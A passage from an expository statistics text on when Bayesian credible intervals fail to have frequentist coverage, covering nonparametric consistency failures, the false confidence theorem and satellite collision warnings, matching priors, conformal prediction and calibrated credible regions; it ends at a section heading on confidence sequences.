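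The prior has almost no influence on the estimated size of the effect. If there is an effect, its 95 per cent credible interval is 0.0054 to 0.0446 with a prior width of 1 and 0.0052 to 0.0443 with a prior width of 0.1. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies to this interval but not to the odds. Choosing a wide prior is cautious for the interval but not for the odds, because the odds in favour of no effect increase without limit as the prior widens.

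Records could show which width is appropriate for the prior. If half of all treatments do nothing and the effects of the rest have a standard deviation of 1, then about 81 per cent of studies of this size with z close to 2.5 are of treatments that do nothing. If that standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the share is about 31 per cent. The p-value is 1.2 per cent in both cases.

### Priors that converge on the wrong answer

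Joseph Doob proved in 1948 that a Bayesian can be certain, under their own prior, that the posterior will converge on the truth. The theorem allows exceptions among values of θ whose total prior probability is zero. In smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior converges on the true value unless the prior rules it out. With infinitely many parameters, there can be a great many exceptions. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior for a die with infinitely many faces that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, but the posterior converges on a different one.

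Bayesians replied that nobody would use such a prior, so Diaconis and Freedman examined one that a practising Bayesian had proposed. Each reading is θ plus an error drawn from an unknown distribution that is symmetric around 0. The prior for θ is normal. The prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet process, which spreads probability over possible distributions around a best guess, here the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails.

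For some true error distributions, the resulting estimate of θ behaves as if the assumed Cauchy distribution were known to be correct. Suppose θ is 0 and every error is either +2 or −2. A Cauchy distribution allows for readings far from its centre, so the likelihood is highest when the centre is close to one of the two groups and the other group is treated as outliers. It peaks at 1.73 and −1.73. On average, each reading favours these values over the true value of 0 by a factor of 1.25, or about five billion to one after 100 readings. A slight surplus of readings on one side gives the value on that side the higher likelihood.

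Diaconis and Freedman smoothed these two points into an error distribution with three peaks, the highest at 0. They proved that in large samples the estimate is near one wrong value about half the time and near its mirror image the other half. The ordinary mean and median of the readings both converge on θ. The estimate does too if the true errors have a single peak, as they more often do, so the prior can mislead only when the data have an unusual shape. To find such weaknesses in advance, Diaconis and Freedman recommend inventing data sets and asking whether the posterior for each would be believable.

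Flat priors are not a safe default in nonparametric regression. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, estimated an unknown function of a long list of yes-or-no characteristics. The estimates always converged on the truth with normal priors on the function, but generally did not with flat priors.

A simpler failure occurs when the number of unknown parameters grows with the data. Bayarri and Berger recount an example that Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948. A laboratory weighs each of many objects twice to estimate the variance of its scale, so every two readings add another unknown weight. Under a default prior that Jeffreys proposed, the estimated variance converges to half the true value. With 1,000 objects and a true variance of 1, the 95 per cent credible interval is roughly 0.47 to 0.53. A different default prior, designed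 for estimating the variance, removes the error. Neither prior expresses an opinion about scales, and it took a frequentist calculation to show which one works.

### Infinitely many parameters

Credible regions can have the wrong coverage even when the posterior converges on the truth. Freedman's 1999 paper studies an infinite list of unknown numbers β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on, which could describe a curve, with later numbers adding finer detail. The data give a reading of each number with error variance 1/n, and the prior for βᵢ is normal with a variance that falls with i, for example 1/i². The Bernstein–von Mises theorem holds for any single βᵢ, but coverage can be wrong for the natural credible region for the whole list, a ball that contains every list within a certain total squared distance of the estimate.

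Bayesian and frequentist calculations give this squared distance different variances. With prior variances of 1/i², the frequentist variance for a fixed list is 7/8 of the Bayesian variance in large samples, and the remaining 1/8 corresponds to a bias that depends on the list. By Freedman's formulas, a 95 per cent credible ball then has about 96 per cent coverage for a typical list, but 84 per cent or less for around 2 per cent of lists drawn from the prior. The bias also drifts as n increases, so for almost every list there are sample sizes at which coverage is close to zero. Arbitrarily close to any list there are others for which the estimate converges so slowly that the ball almost always misses them once n is large enough.

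If the prior variances fall exponentially instead, the Bayesian and frequentist distributions of the squared distance agree again in large samples. Freedman concluded that anyone who wants frequentist coverage in such a problem has to compute it. Similar problems arise when the number of parameters is finite but large, because the data outweigh the prior only if the sample is large relative to that number.

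Wasserman gives a simple frequentist alternative to the Bayesian method for estimating F(x), the share of a population at or below x, for every x at once. The frequentist takes the share of the sample at or below x and adds and subtracts √(log(2/0.05)/(2n)), which is 0.136 with 100 observations. For any population, this band contains the whole of F at least 95 per cent of the time. The usual Bayesian band, which comes from a Dirichlet process prior, has a worst-case coverage of zero, as noted earlier.

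This can happen when the prior's best guess places the population where no data ever fall. Suppose that guess carries the weight of 10 observations and lies entirely below 50, while the population lies entirely above 50. The true value of F(50) is then zero, but with 100 real observations its posterior mean is 9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the band consists of the usual 95 per cent limits at each x, its lower limit at 50 is always above zero. With 10,000 observations the posterior mean is only 0.1 per cent, but the lower limit is still above zero. The band's coverage is therefore zero in both cases, although an error of a tenth of a percentage point would not matter for most purposes.

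### A survey with known sampling rates

The most disputed example comes from a 1997 paper by Robins and Ritov, *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*. They argued that methods based only on the likelihood run into major difficulties when data are missing at random in a way that depends on many variables. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) presents a version of the problem and illustrates part of it with a survey of students.

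Suppose a university wants to know θ, the share of its students who are firstborn. It has detailed information X about each student and selects each one for a survey with known probability g(X). It learns whether a student is firstborn only if that student is selected. The unknown function β(X) is the share of firstborns among students with characteristics X.

The frequentist solution, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, weights each answer by 1/g(X), so a student who had a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four. The sum of the weighted answers divided by the total number of students, selected or not, is correct on average for any function β. If g is never too close to zero, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

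In the likelihood, g appears only in a factor that does not involve β, and this factor cancels in Bayes' rule. A Bayesian whose prior for β does not depend on g therefore reaches the same posterior whether or not g is known. But without g, the question may have no answer. Ritov and colleagues let g alternate between 1/4 and 3/4 across such fine categories of X that no two students in the data share a category. They compare two possibilities:

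- β is 5/8 for everyone, so θ is 5/8
- β equals g, so θ is 1/2

In both cases, half of the students are selected, and 5/8 of those selected are firstborn. Anyone who ignores g therefore sees the same data in both cases, but weighting by 1/g gives the right answer in each.

A prior for so many unknowns can also imply much stronger beliefs than its author intended. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, points out that independent priors on thousands of parameters imply near-certainty about their average. Suppose there are a million categories of student, each with its own β and a flat prior between 0 and 1. Under this prior, θ is practically certain to be within 0.001 of one half. If 1,000 selected students are all firstborn, the estimate of θ rises from 50 to 50.02 per cent. An analyst can avoid this by assuming that the categories share an unknown average, but the posterior then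 follows the data from the selected students and gives 5/8 in both of the cases above.

According to Wasserman, a Bayesian region with correct coverage in this problem shrinks at a logarithmic rate at best. At that rate, halving the width requires squaring the sample size, for example from 1,000 to a million, whereas the frequentist interval halves in width when the sample is four times as large.

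One Bayesian reply is to assume that β is smooth, so that similar students provide information about each other. Ritov and colleagues agree that if β follows a smooth model with a few parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies and the Bayesian estimate is more accurate than the weighted one. But with hundreds of characteristics, few students are similar in all of them, and the data can hardly test whether β is smooth.

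Another reply is to build g into the prior, and some such priors essentially reproduce the weighted estimate. Ritov and colleagues object that these priors do not represent beliefs, since learning how the university selected students is no reason to change one's mind about who is firstborn. The objection is convincing for birth order but weaker when the survey's designers set the selection rates using knowledge related to the answer. In the second case above, g is exactly the probability that a student is firstborn, and a Bayesian who thought such a link possible would have a good reason to include g in the prior.

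A third reply uses Doob's theorem. Ritov and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the Bayesian estimate also converges at the 1/√n rate if a suitable frequentist estimator exists, except at parameter values whose total prior probability is zero. Someone who fully believes the prior can ignore these exceptions. Ritov objects that hardly anyone can hold real beliefs about thousands of parameters in such detail, and that the Bayesian methods that do work in these models are in effect frequentist procedures that use Bayesian techniques.

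### Large models in which coverage is correct

Much recent research looks for large models in which credible intervals for one quantity of interest still have the right coverage. *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method* (2026) notes that convergence on the truth does not guarantee this coverage. Each combination of model, prior and quantity therefore generally needs its own proof.

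*A semi-parametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem at rate $n^{-3/2}$ for frequency estimation* (2026) gives a case in which more data removes the influence of the prior on estimates of a repeating signal's frequency. The signal's shape is also unknown, which amounts to infinitely many extra parameters. In large samples, 95 per cent credible intervals for the frequency are also 95 per cent confidence intervals. They shrink unusually fast, becoming eight times narrower when the sample is four times as large. The same prior works for a wide range of signal shapes, so the analyst does not need to know in advance how smooth the signal is.

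Causal inference has a difficulty like the one in the student survey, because the chance of receiving a treatment may depend on many characteristics. *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference* (2025) gives a Bernstein–von Mises type theorem for this setting. The paper models both the treatment and the outcome and does not need strict smoothness conditions on the chance of treatment, but the theorem assumes that the error variances are known.

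Other results have conditions that are harder to check. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models* (2026) covers regressions with many candidate variables, of which only a few matter. Its proof of coverage relies on the method selecting exactly those few with probability approaching 1. In a real data set, the method can easily miss a weak effect without the analyst knowing.

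If a regression has many effects and its signal is weak compared with the noise, the prior may never lose its influence. For such regressions, *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) gives a formula for the average coverage of credible intervals in large samples. As in smaller models, the average coverage of 95 per cent intervals is 95 per cent if the prior matches the actual distribution of the effects. The formula also gives the average coverage when the prior does not match.

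## The false confidence theorem and satellite collision warnings

A flat prior can mislead even with only two parameters, if the data are poor and the question concerns a nonlinear function of the parameters, such as a distance. Satellite operators face this problem whenever two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other, which is called a conjunction.

### Probability dilution

Operators predict, with some error, where two objects will be at the moment of closest approach. Analysts usually work in two dimensions, on the plane of closest approach. On this plane, θ is the true displacement of one object from the other, and the objects collide if the length of θ is less than R, their combined radius. The tracking data give a measured displacement y, which is θ plus a normal error with standard deviation σ in each direction.

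With a flat prior, the posterior for θ is a normal distribution centred on y. The collision probability is the part of it that lies within R of zero, and it is highest when y is zero, which means that the objects appear to be heading straight for each other. It is then

1 − exp(−R²/(2σ²)).

If σ equals R, the posterior probability of collision is at most 39 per cent. If σ is ten times R, it is at most 0.5 per cent, so the posterior probability of safe passage is at least 99.5 per cent whatever the data, even when the objects are on a direct collision course.

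Past a certain point, worse tracking data therefore appear to lower the risk, an effect called probability dilution. Suppose the measured distance is 5R. As σ grows, the collision probability rises to about 1.5 per cent at σ = 3.5R, then falls to 0.44 per cent at σ = 10R.

How much harm this does depends on the collision probability at which the operator acts. The last column of the table gives the share of dead-centre collisions that an operator would miss by moving a satellite only when that probability exceeds 1 in 10,000.

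| Tracking error σ | Highest possible collision probability | Dead-centre collisions missed |
|---|---|---|
| R | 39% | under 0.1% |
| 10R | 0.50% | 2% |
| 30R | 0.056% | 18% |
| 50R | 0.020% | 50% |
| 100R | 0.005% | 100% |

At σ = 10R the rule still works well, because the threshold is far below 0.5 per cent. Once σ exceeds about 71R, no data can trigger a manoeuvre. For a combined radius of 10 metres, this limit is a tracking error of about 700 metres.

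### The theorem and its proof

In 2019 Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson published a theorem showing that dilution is a special case of a more general problem, which they call false confidence. The theorem applies to any method that turns data into a probability distribution for θ with a bounded density, including Bayesian posteriors from continuous priors and Fisher's fiducial distributions. For any true value of θ, and any probability and frequency below 100 per cent, there is a false proposition about θ to which the method assigns at least that probability at least that often.

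The proof uses a small region around the true value of θ. The region's posterior probability is at most its size times the maximum of the posterior density. Making the region small enough therefore makes this probability arbitrarily small in an arbitrarily large share of data sets. In those data sets, the false proposition "θ is outside this region" has a posterior probability close to 1.

In the running example with a flat prior, the posterior is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Its density never exceeds 0.399, so an interval of width 0.1 holds at most 4 per cent of the probability. If θ is 2, the false claim "θ is not within 0.05 of 2" has a posterior probability of at least 96 per cent, whatever the reading.

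A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The False Confidence Theorem and Bayesian Reasoning* compares the proof to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole, when anyone would have been nearly certain before the shot that the bullet would land outside that circle. The comparison is fair, because only someone who knows that θ is 2 would single out the interval around 2. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, answer that a proposition is true or false whether or not anyone knows which, and that the definition of calibration also refers to the unknown true value. Both points are correct, but they do not show that anyone would want to test such a proposition. The theorem guarantees that some false proposition will get a high probability, but not that the proposition matters.

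### The Martin–Liu criterion

Martin and Chuanhai Liu had proposed a criterion that rules out false confidence altogether. Let b(A) be the degree of support, between 0 and 1, that a method gives to a proposition A after seeing the data. The method is valid in their sense if

P(b(A) > 1 − α | θ) ≤ α,

for every proposition A, every value of θ that makes A false, and every α between 0 and 1. For example, no false proposition may get more than 95 per cent support in more than 5 per cent of data sets. Neyman's coverage requirement concerns one interval for each data set, while this one concerns everything that a user might ask about θ.

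Probabilities cannot meet the criterion because they are additive, meaning that the probabilities of a proposition and its opposite sum to 1. With a continuous posterior, the probability that θ is exactly 2 is zero, so "θ is not exactly 2" gets a probability of 100 per cent from all data, including data that arise when θ is 2. Narrow intervals cause a similar problem, because a low probability that θ is within 0.05 of 2 forces a high probability that it is not, even if the data provide little evidence about either.

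A study could require protection from false confidence only for the few propositions it examines. Martin (2016), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, accepts this for a single analysis but not for software, because its author cannot know what questions users will ask. The argument is reasonable, although software could partly address this problem by warning users about the risky questions.

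### Possibility measures

A possibility measure satisfies the criterion by giving up additivity. It is built from confidence intervals of every level, nested inside one another. For a reading of 3, the 50 per cent interval runs from 2.33 to 3.67 and the 95 per cent interval from 1.04 to 4.96. The possibility of a single value of θ is 1 minus the level of the smallest interval that reaches it. It is 100 per cent for θ = 3, 32 per cent for θ = 2 and 5 per cent for θ = 1.04, which are the usual two-sided p-values. Two rules extend this to propositions:

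- The possibility of a proposition is the highest possibility of any value that makes it true.
- The support for a proposition is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite.

"θ exceeds 2" therefore has 68 per cent support, and "θ is at most 2" has none. The remaining 32 per cent is assigned to neither claim. The flat-prior posterior gave the two claims 84 and 16 per cent.

The proof of validity is short. If A is false, the true θ is one of the values that make its opposite true, so the possibility of the opposite is at least that of the true θ. Support for a false A can therefore exceed 95 per cent only when the possibility of the true θ is below 5 per cent, which means the 95 per cent interval has missed it. This happens in at most 5 per cent of data sets. For example, when θ is 2, the false claim "θ is not within 0.05 of 2" gets more than 95 per cent support in 4.4 per cent of data sets,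 whereas its posterior probability is at least 96 per cent every time. The 5 per cent limit also covers all propositions at once, including any chosen after seeing the data.

Any nested regions with correct coverage can be used, including credible regions adjusted for coverage. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) gives a general recipe based on the likelihood. The possibility of a value is the probability, if that value were true, of getting data that fit it no better than the observed data do. Fit is measured by the likelihood at that value divided by the maximum likelihood over all values.

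Martin also addresses de Finetti's betting argument, which requires a person to buy and sell a bet at the same price. Martin sees no reason for that when information is incomplete. Someone with the reading of 3 could buy a ticket that pays £1 if θ exceeds 2 for up to 68 pence, and refuse to sell one for less than £1. No opponent can use these prices to guarantee that this person loses money, but the person declines many bets that a Bayesian would take.

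Martin acknowledges that a method that gives zero support to everything is valid but useless. A valid method should therefore also be judged by how much support it gives to true propositions. Martin reports that in large samples the likelihood-based version is as efficient as the standard methods, and *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) looks for the best valid possibility measures. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) notes that possibility measures also depend on data that might have occurred but did not. They therefore conflict with the likelihood principle and, like confidence intervals, require knowledge of the sampling plan.

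### Which false propositions matter

Martin reported in *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) that most statisticians had dismissed the theorem, apparently because they thought it affected only trivial propositions. In the running example, one-sided claims such as "θ exceeds 2" are indeed safe with a flat prior, because a false claim of this kind gets a posterior probability above 95 per cent in at most 5 per cent of data sets.

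False confidence becomes serious when an analyst reduces several parameters to one nonlinear quantity. In *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, Carmichael and Williams (2018) simulated two normal populations with averages of 0.1 and 0.01, so the ratio of the averages is 10. With 100 observations from each and a standard deviation of 1, the range from 6 to 14 got at most 5 per cent of the posterior probability in over 80 per cent of data sets. The case is hard for any method because the standard error of the second average is ten times the average itself, so the data give little information about whether it is positive. A frequentist interval for such a ratio must sometimes be infinitely long, whereas the posterior here usually gave high probability to a false conclusion. Carmichael and Williams conclude that there is still little theory about when false confidence matters.

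Martin's 2016 paper gives a similar example involving the ratio of a population's standard deviation to its average. The true ratio was 10, and each simulated data set had ten observations. The false claim that the ratio is at most 9 often received a probability close to 1, even though the prior had been designed for estimating this ratio.

Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that the existence of affected propositions is in a sense "obvious", and uses a geometric argument to identify a class of them. Suppose θ is a point in a plane at distance 1 from the origin, measured with errors of standard deviation 1 in each direction. The proposition "the distance is greater than 1" is then false, though only just. The circle of radius 1 around the origin passes through θ, and a straight line touches the circle there. With a flat prior, the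 posterior probability of the region beyond the line is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100 per cent over repeated data sets, like a one-sided p-value. The region outside the circle includes everything beyond the line and more, so its posterior probability is always higher, and in this example it never falls below about 61 per cent.

The same argument applies to the complement of any convex region with a curved boundary, including the region outside the collision circle. A flat prior over the plane also favors large distances. The area of a thin ring around the origin is proportional to its radius, so distances near 10R get ten times as much prior weight as distances near R. When the tracking data are poor, this weighting dominates.

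Martin's 2025 review responds to the charge that the false confidence theorem is trivial with an example in which an analyst fits a straight line to 25 points. The true line crosses zero at −3, but the posterior often gives a high probability to the claim that it crosses to the right of −1. Martin adds that the size of a proposition should not matter, since small regions can contain the truth. This argument persuades only people who have no prior information, because anyone who has reason to think that θ is spread over a wide range has reason to give a small region a low probability.

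### Confidence distributions as an alternative

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, blame false confidence on the Bayesian calculation rather than on probability itself. They recommend a confidence distribution, which assigns probabilities to values of a parameter without using a prior, so that its upper limits have correct coverage at every level. The essential step is to construct it directly for the distance between the satellites rather than for the two coordinates.

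In one simulation, two satellites had a combined radius of 2 and a true distance of 1.99, so they would barely collide. The Bayesian probability of safe passage rose as the noise increased. The confidence distribution gave safe passage more than 95 per cent confidence in only about 5 per cent of data sets. In one example with a measured distance of 5 and σ = 2.5, the confidence in a collision was 22 per cent, while the posterior probability was just under 5 per cent.

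This solves the navigator's problem, but its numbers also need careful reading. Suppose the measured distance equals R and σ is 10R. The posterior probability of a collision is 0.5 per cent, and the confidence in a collision is 99.5 per cent. Neither number is a strong finding, because the data are nearly uninformative. A possibility measure built from circles around the measured position gives no support to either a collision or safe passage.

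In their 2021 reply, Martin, Balch and Ferson accept that navigators need only one-sided claims about distance, but argue that confidence distributions can still have false confidence for other claims. If the true distance is 2, the claim "the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5" is false, but the confidence distribution tends to give it high confidence. They propose turning the confidence distribution into a possibility measure by using its nested intervals.

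*Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that the theorem does not apply to the confidence distribution for distance, because the theorem assumes a bounded density and this distribution puts positive probability on exactly zero. The objection to the proof is valid, but confidence in the simulated claim is still high. The paper also offers a "null belief theorem" against measures built from nested regions. Such measures do have the opposite weakness, in that they can give too little support to true claims. In the running example, if θ is 2, the true claim "θ is within 0.05 of 2" gets zero support from about 96 per cent of readings and at most 4 per cent support from the rest.

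### When the low probability is correct

The LessWrong commenter thinks a low collision probability is reasonable for two satellites about which little is known, since collisions are rare for any given pair. Martin agrees that false confidence is not a concern when the prior is genuine. For satellites, this depends on whether the flat prior describes real conjunctions. If true displacements are spread evenly over an area much wider than the tracking error, the flat prior is approximately right, and about 1 in 200 conjunctions assigned a collision probability of 0.5 per cent would end in a collision. An outsider could check part of this using later, more accurate tracking of the same objects.

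An operator could be right about this frequency and still miss most collisions. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, reported Balch's preferred standard in *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020): "Prove to me this conjunction will not result in a collision." An operator can apply this standard with a possibility measure by raising an alarm unless safe passage has at least 95 per cent support. The alarm then goes off whenever the measured distance is less than R + 2.45σ, and it misses at most 5 per cent of collisions, no matter how poor the data are.

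The rule's drawback is false alarms. If true displacements are spread evenly, it produces about 12 alarms for every real collision when σ equals R, 650 when σ is 10R and 15,000 when σ is 50R. At σ = 50R, the 1-in-10,000 rule produces about 3,500 alarms per collision but misses half of dead-centre collisions. The choice between the rules depends on the costs of a manoeuvre, a collision and better tracking, which reduces both false alarms and missed collisions.

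### Collision warnings since the theorem

False alarms once led to so many unnecessary manoeuvres that operators assessed collision risk only in special circumstances. Collision probability, which came into use during the Space Shuttle programme, made routine assessment practical and became the standard measure.

Specialists also knew about dilution before the theorem. Cunen and colleagues report that expert assessors assume no collision will occur and use a high collision probability to pick out the dangerous conjunctions. They do not treat a low probability as a guarantee of safety. This avoids the worst misreading, but it does not help when poor data produce a low probability for a collision that will happen.

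Statisticians have since proposed replacing the collision probability with direct inference on the miss distance, the distance at closest approach. *Space Oddity?* (2021) argues that the collision probability tends to be too low and recommends confidence intervals for the miss distance and tests of whether it exceeds a safety threshold. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, start from the hypothesis that the miss distance is small and ask how likely the data are to make an unsafe conjunction look safe. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) compares the two approaches on a large set of real conjunctions from NASA. It also shows mathematically that the collision probability is systematically lower than the p-value from the test, as in the example, where they are 5 and 22 per cent.

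Official practice has changed less. The handbooks in use in 2024 still recommended the collision probability. In August 2026 NASA issued the second revision of its collision avoidance handbook and described the changes to the main text as "minor content updates" (NASA, 2026).

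## Methods that use a prior and still guarantee an error rate

Neyman's proof of coverage works for any choice of acceptance regions, as long as the region for each θ has a probability of 95 per cent when that θ is true. A statistician can therefore use a prior to choose the regions. The prior affects how wide the intervals are, but their coverage stays at 95 per cent even if the prior is bad.

John Pratt derived an interval of this kind in the early 1960s. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (2022) describes it as having the smallest average width under the prior among all intervals with exactly 95 per cent coverage at every θ. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (2016) explains that the region for each θ contains the readings that are most probable under θ relative to their probability under the prior as a whole. In the running example, with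 a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a reading of 0 gives the interval −1.64 to 1.64, 16 per cent shorter than the ordinary confidence interval. A reading of 3 gives 0.43 to 4.64, slightly longer than the ordinary interval, and a reading of 10 gives 2.79 to 11.64, more than twice as long.

### Priors chosen to match coverage

A statistician with no prior information can choose the prior that gives credible intervals the right coverage. In the running example, the flat prior does this exactly. In 1963, Welch and Peers found the prior that does it approximately in other one-parameter models. According to *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics* (2008), Ghosh and Mukerjee later introduced the name "probability matching prior".

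*Objective Priors* (2011) gives an informal derivation. In large samples the maximum likelihood estimate is roughly normal around θ with variance 1/(nI(θ)), where I is the Fisher information. This differs from the instrument of the running example because the variance changes with θ. Suppose the statistician measures θ on a new scale φ = g(θ), where the slope of g is √I(θ). On the new scale the variance is 1/n everywhere, so a flat prior on φ gives the right coverage. Translated back to the original scale, the flat prior becomes

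prior density of θ ∝ √I(θ),

which is the prior that Jeffreys had proposed. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, it is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)).

The match is only approximate in most models. With the Jeffreys prior, the coverage error of a one-sided limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas with other smooth priors it generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In small samples the error can be large. If a detector counts rare events whose average number μ is unknown, and it records none, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 1.92. If μ is 2, the detector records nothing 13.5 per cent of the time, and the limit is then below μ, so its coverage is 86.5 per cent.

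For such counts the flat prior does better. When the detector records nothing, it gives an upper limit of 3.00, the same as the frequentist limit. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) notes that the two upper limits are identical for every count, and that particle physicists nearly always use the flat prior because they mostly report upper limits. Matching the frequentist lower limits requires a prior proportional to 1/μ instead, so the right prior can depend on which limit matters.

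In models with several parameters, how closely an interval's probability under the prior matches its coverage rate also depends on which parameter the statistician wants to estimate. Sometimes the match is still exact, as for the average of normal measurements with unknown standard deviation σ, where a prior proportional to 1/σ reproduces Student's t interval. In other models the match can be improved only up to a point. *Objective Priors* shows that for the correlation between two normal variables, no prior reduces the coverage error to the next order, 1/n^1.5.

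Bayarri and Berger report a case in which approximate matching works well with little data. As in the influenza example, the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease depends on three rates. In this case, each rate is estimated from only 20 people. The analyst gives each rate a Jeffreys prior, draws 10,000 sets of rates from the posterior, calculates the probability for each set and reports the middle 95 per cent of the results. For three choices of the true rates, the intervals missed the true probability between 4.7 and 5.6 per cent of the time, about equally often on each side. A standard frequentist method based on log odds missed between 0.2 and 4.4 per cent of the time, and in one case nearly all its misses were on the same side. The Bayesian intervals were also shorter on average.

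A matching prior comes from the sampling model, so it cannot express anyone's opinion about θ or bring in outside information. The next three methods accept any prior.

### A Bayesian prediction with guaranteed coverage

Wasserman followed the list of Bayesian coverage failures with a way to guarantee coverage for predictions. It adapts conformal prediction, a method that Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book. The aim is a region that will contain the next observation 95 per cent of the time. To decide whether a value z belongs in the region, given n past observations, the analyst takes these steps:

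1. Add z to the data as if it had been observed.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to all n + 1 values and compute the predictive density, which shows how probable the prior and model make each possible new value.
3. Look up this density at each of the n + 1 values. Call the results D₁ to Dₙ₊₁, with Dₙ₊₁ for z.
4. Compute the p-value of z, the share of the n + 1 values whose density is no higher than that of z:

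   p(z) = (number of i from 1 to n + 1 with Dᵢ ≤ Dₙ₊₁) / (n + 1).
5. Keep z if p(z) is at least 5 per cent.

The proof requires only that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same values is equally probable. If z is the value that actually comes next, steps 2 and 3 treat all n + 1 values alike, because the posterior does not depend on the order of the data. The new value is therefore as likely as any other to have the lowest density. With 20 past observations, its p-value is below 5 per cent only if it has the lowest density of all 21 values, which has probability 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The region thus contains the next observation at least 95 per cent of the time, even if the prior and the model are both wrong.

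The count in step 4 must include z itself. The formula in Wasserman's paper omits it, but *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) gives the correct version. The omission matters in small samples. Wasserman's illustration shows a finite 95 per cent region based on two past observations. Under the printed formula, such a region would miss the new value whenever that value had the lowest density of the three, which happens a third of the time. Under the correct formula, the region is finite only with 20 or more observations.

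Suppose θ is 5 but the prior is badly wrong. It is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, which gives it the weight of 100 readings of 0. Twenty readings average 5, and the largest is 6.9. The Bayesian 95 per cent prediction interval runs from −1.1 to 2.8 and would contain the next reading about 1.4 per cent of the time. The conformal region from the same prior runs from −5.3 to 6.9. It has the right coverage, but it is about three times as long as a good interval, and most of it covers values that readings are very unlikely to take.

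*Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes this as the characteristic failure of such methods, because they stay valid but can become much less efficient. It proposes a version that also protects efficiency. It also cites a 2023 result by Hoff that, under mild conditions, a conformal method based on the predictive density does at least as well, on average under the prior, as any other conformal method with the same or higher coverage.

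The method can require a lot of computing, because the analyst needs a new posterior for every candidate z. *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (2026) adapts the method to measuring how closely a quantum state matches its target, and describes a shortcut that reweights one set of posterior draws. Deliu and Liseo also develop a "split" version, which fits the model to one part of the data and ranks the new value against the rest. It needs only one fit, but leaves less data for both fitting and ranking.

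The 95 per cent is an average over both past data and the next observation. When the split version uses 20 observations for ranking, about one data set in eight gives a region that contains fewer than 90 per cent of later observations.

### Recalibrating a credible region

*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) is written for psychologists, who often use a default prior for convenience and rarely explain how it relates to their beliefs. Its method keeps the shape of the credible region for the parameters and changes the percentage attached to it.

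For a reading of 3, the credible interval runs from 0.11 to 2.89, and each end is 1.39 from the posterior mean. The posterior mean would be at least that far from θ about 55 per cent of the time if θ were 2.89, but less than 1 per cent of the time if θ were 0.11. The method uses the larger figure, so the interval has a confidence level of only 45 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence level requires a wider interval, from −1.64 to 4.64.

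In general, the analyst starts with a family of nested credible regions. Each possible θ has a p-value, the probability, if that θ were true, of data that put it at least as far out in the family as the observed data do. The calibrated error rate of a region is the highest p-value on its boundary. The true θ is on the boundary of one of the regions, so the error rate of that region is at least the p-value of the true θ. That p-value is below 5 per cent in at most 5 per cent of data sets, so the calibrated 95 per cent region misses the true θ at most 5 per cent of the time.

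With many parameters there is usually no formula for the highest p-value, so Liu and colleagues search for it by simulation:

- Start at a point on the boundary and shift all the parameters slightly, once in a random direction and once in the opposite direction.
- Simulate a data set at each of the two shifted points, and record whether it is at least as extreme as the observed data.
- Use the difference as a rough estimate of the slope of the p-value, take a small step uphill and return to the boundary.
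- After 50,000 steps, average the later positions and simulate 10,000 more data sets there to compute the p-value.

Each step needs only two simulated data sets, however many parameters there are. The guarantee applies to the true maximum, so a search that stops below it will overstate the confidence.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a regression in which both the average and the spread of the outcome depend on other variables. One version of the regression had 6 parameters and the other had 20, and each data set had 100 observations. They used a strong prior with a scale of 0.5 and a weak one with a scale of 25. The true parameters were drawn from normal distributions that matched neither prior, set to fixed values, or drawn from the strong prior. They simulated 512 data sets for each combination.

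As the theory predicts, ordinary Bayesian regions from the strong prior were valid when the true parameters came from that prior. They missed the true values too often in several other cases, especially with 20 parameters and for statements about all the parameters at once. For those statements the weak prior was often worse than the strong one, so the advice to choose a wider prior when in doubt, which works for a single parameter, can fail with 20. The calibrated regions were valid in almost every condition.

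With only 512 data sets, a measured error rate between 3.1 and 6.9 per cent is compatible with a true rate of 5 per cent. In two conditions with 20 parameters, the software that draws from the posterior failed to converge in 142 and 150 of the 512 data sets. The main comparison leaves those cases out of the ordinary Bayesian results. In a second study, which used a model for correlated test scores, the ordinary Bayesian regions were generally valid and sometimes too wide. Liu and colleagues conclude that common Bayesian practice is not always a problem.

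They also analysed data from 82 patients hospitalised for depression. The ordinary Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that the spread of depression scores changes with fatalism, the belief that events are predetermined. After calibration the evidence was only moderate, with a p-value between 5 and 10 per cent.

### Confidence sequences

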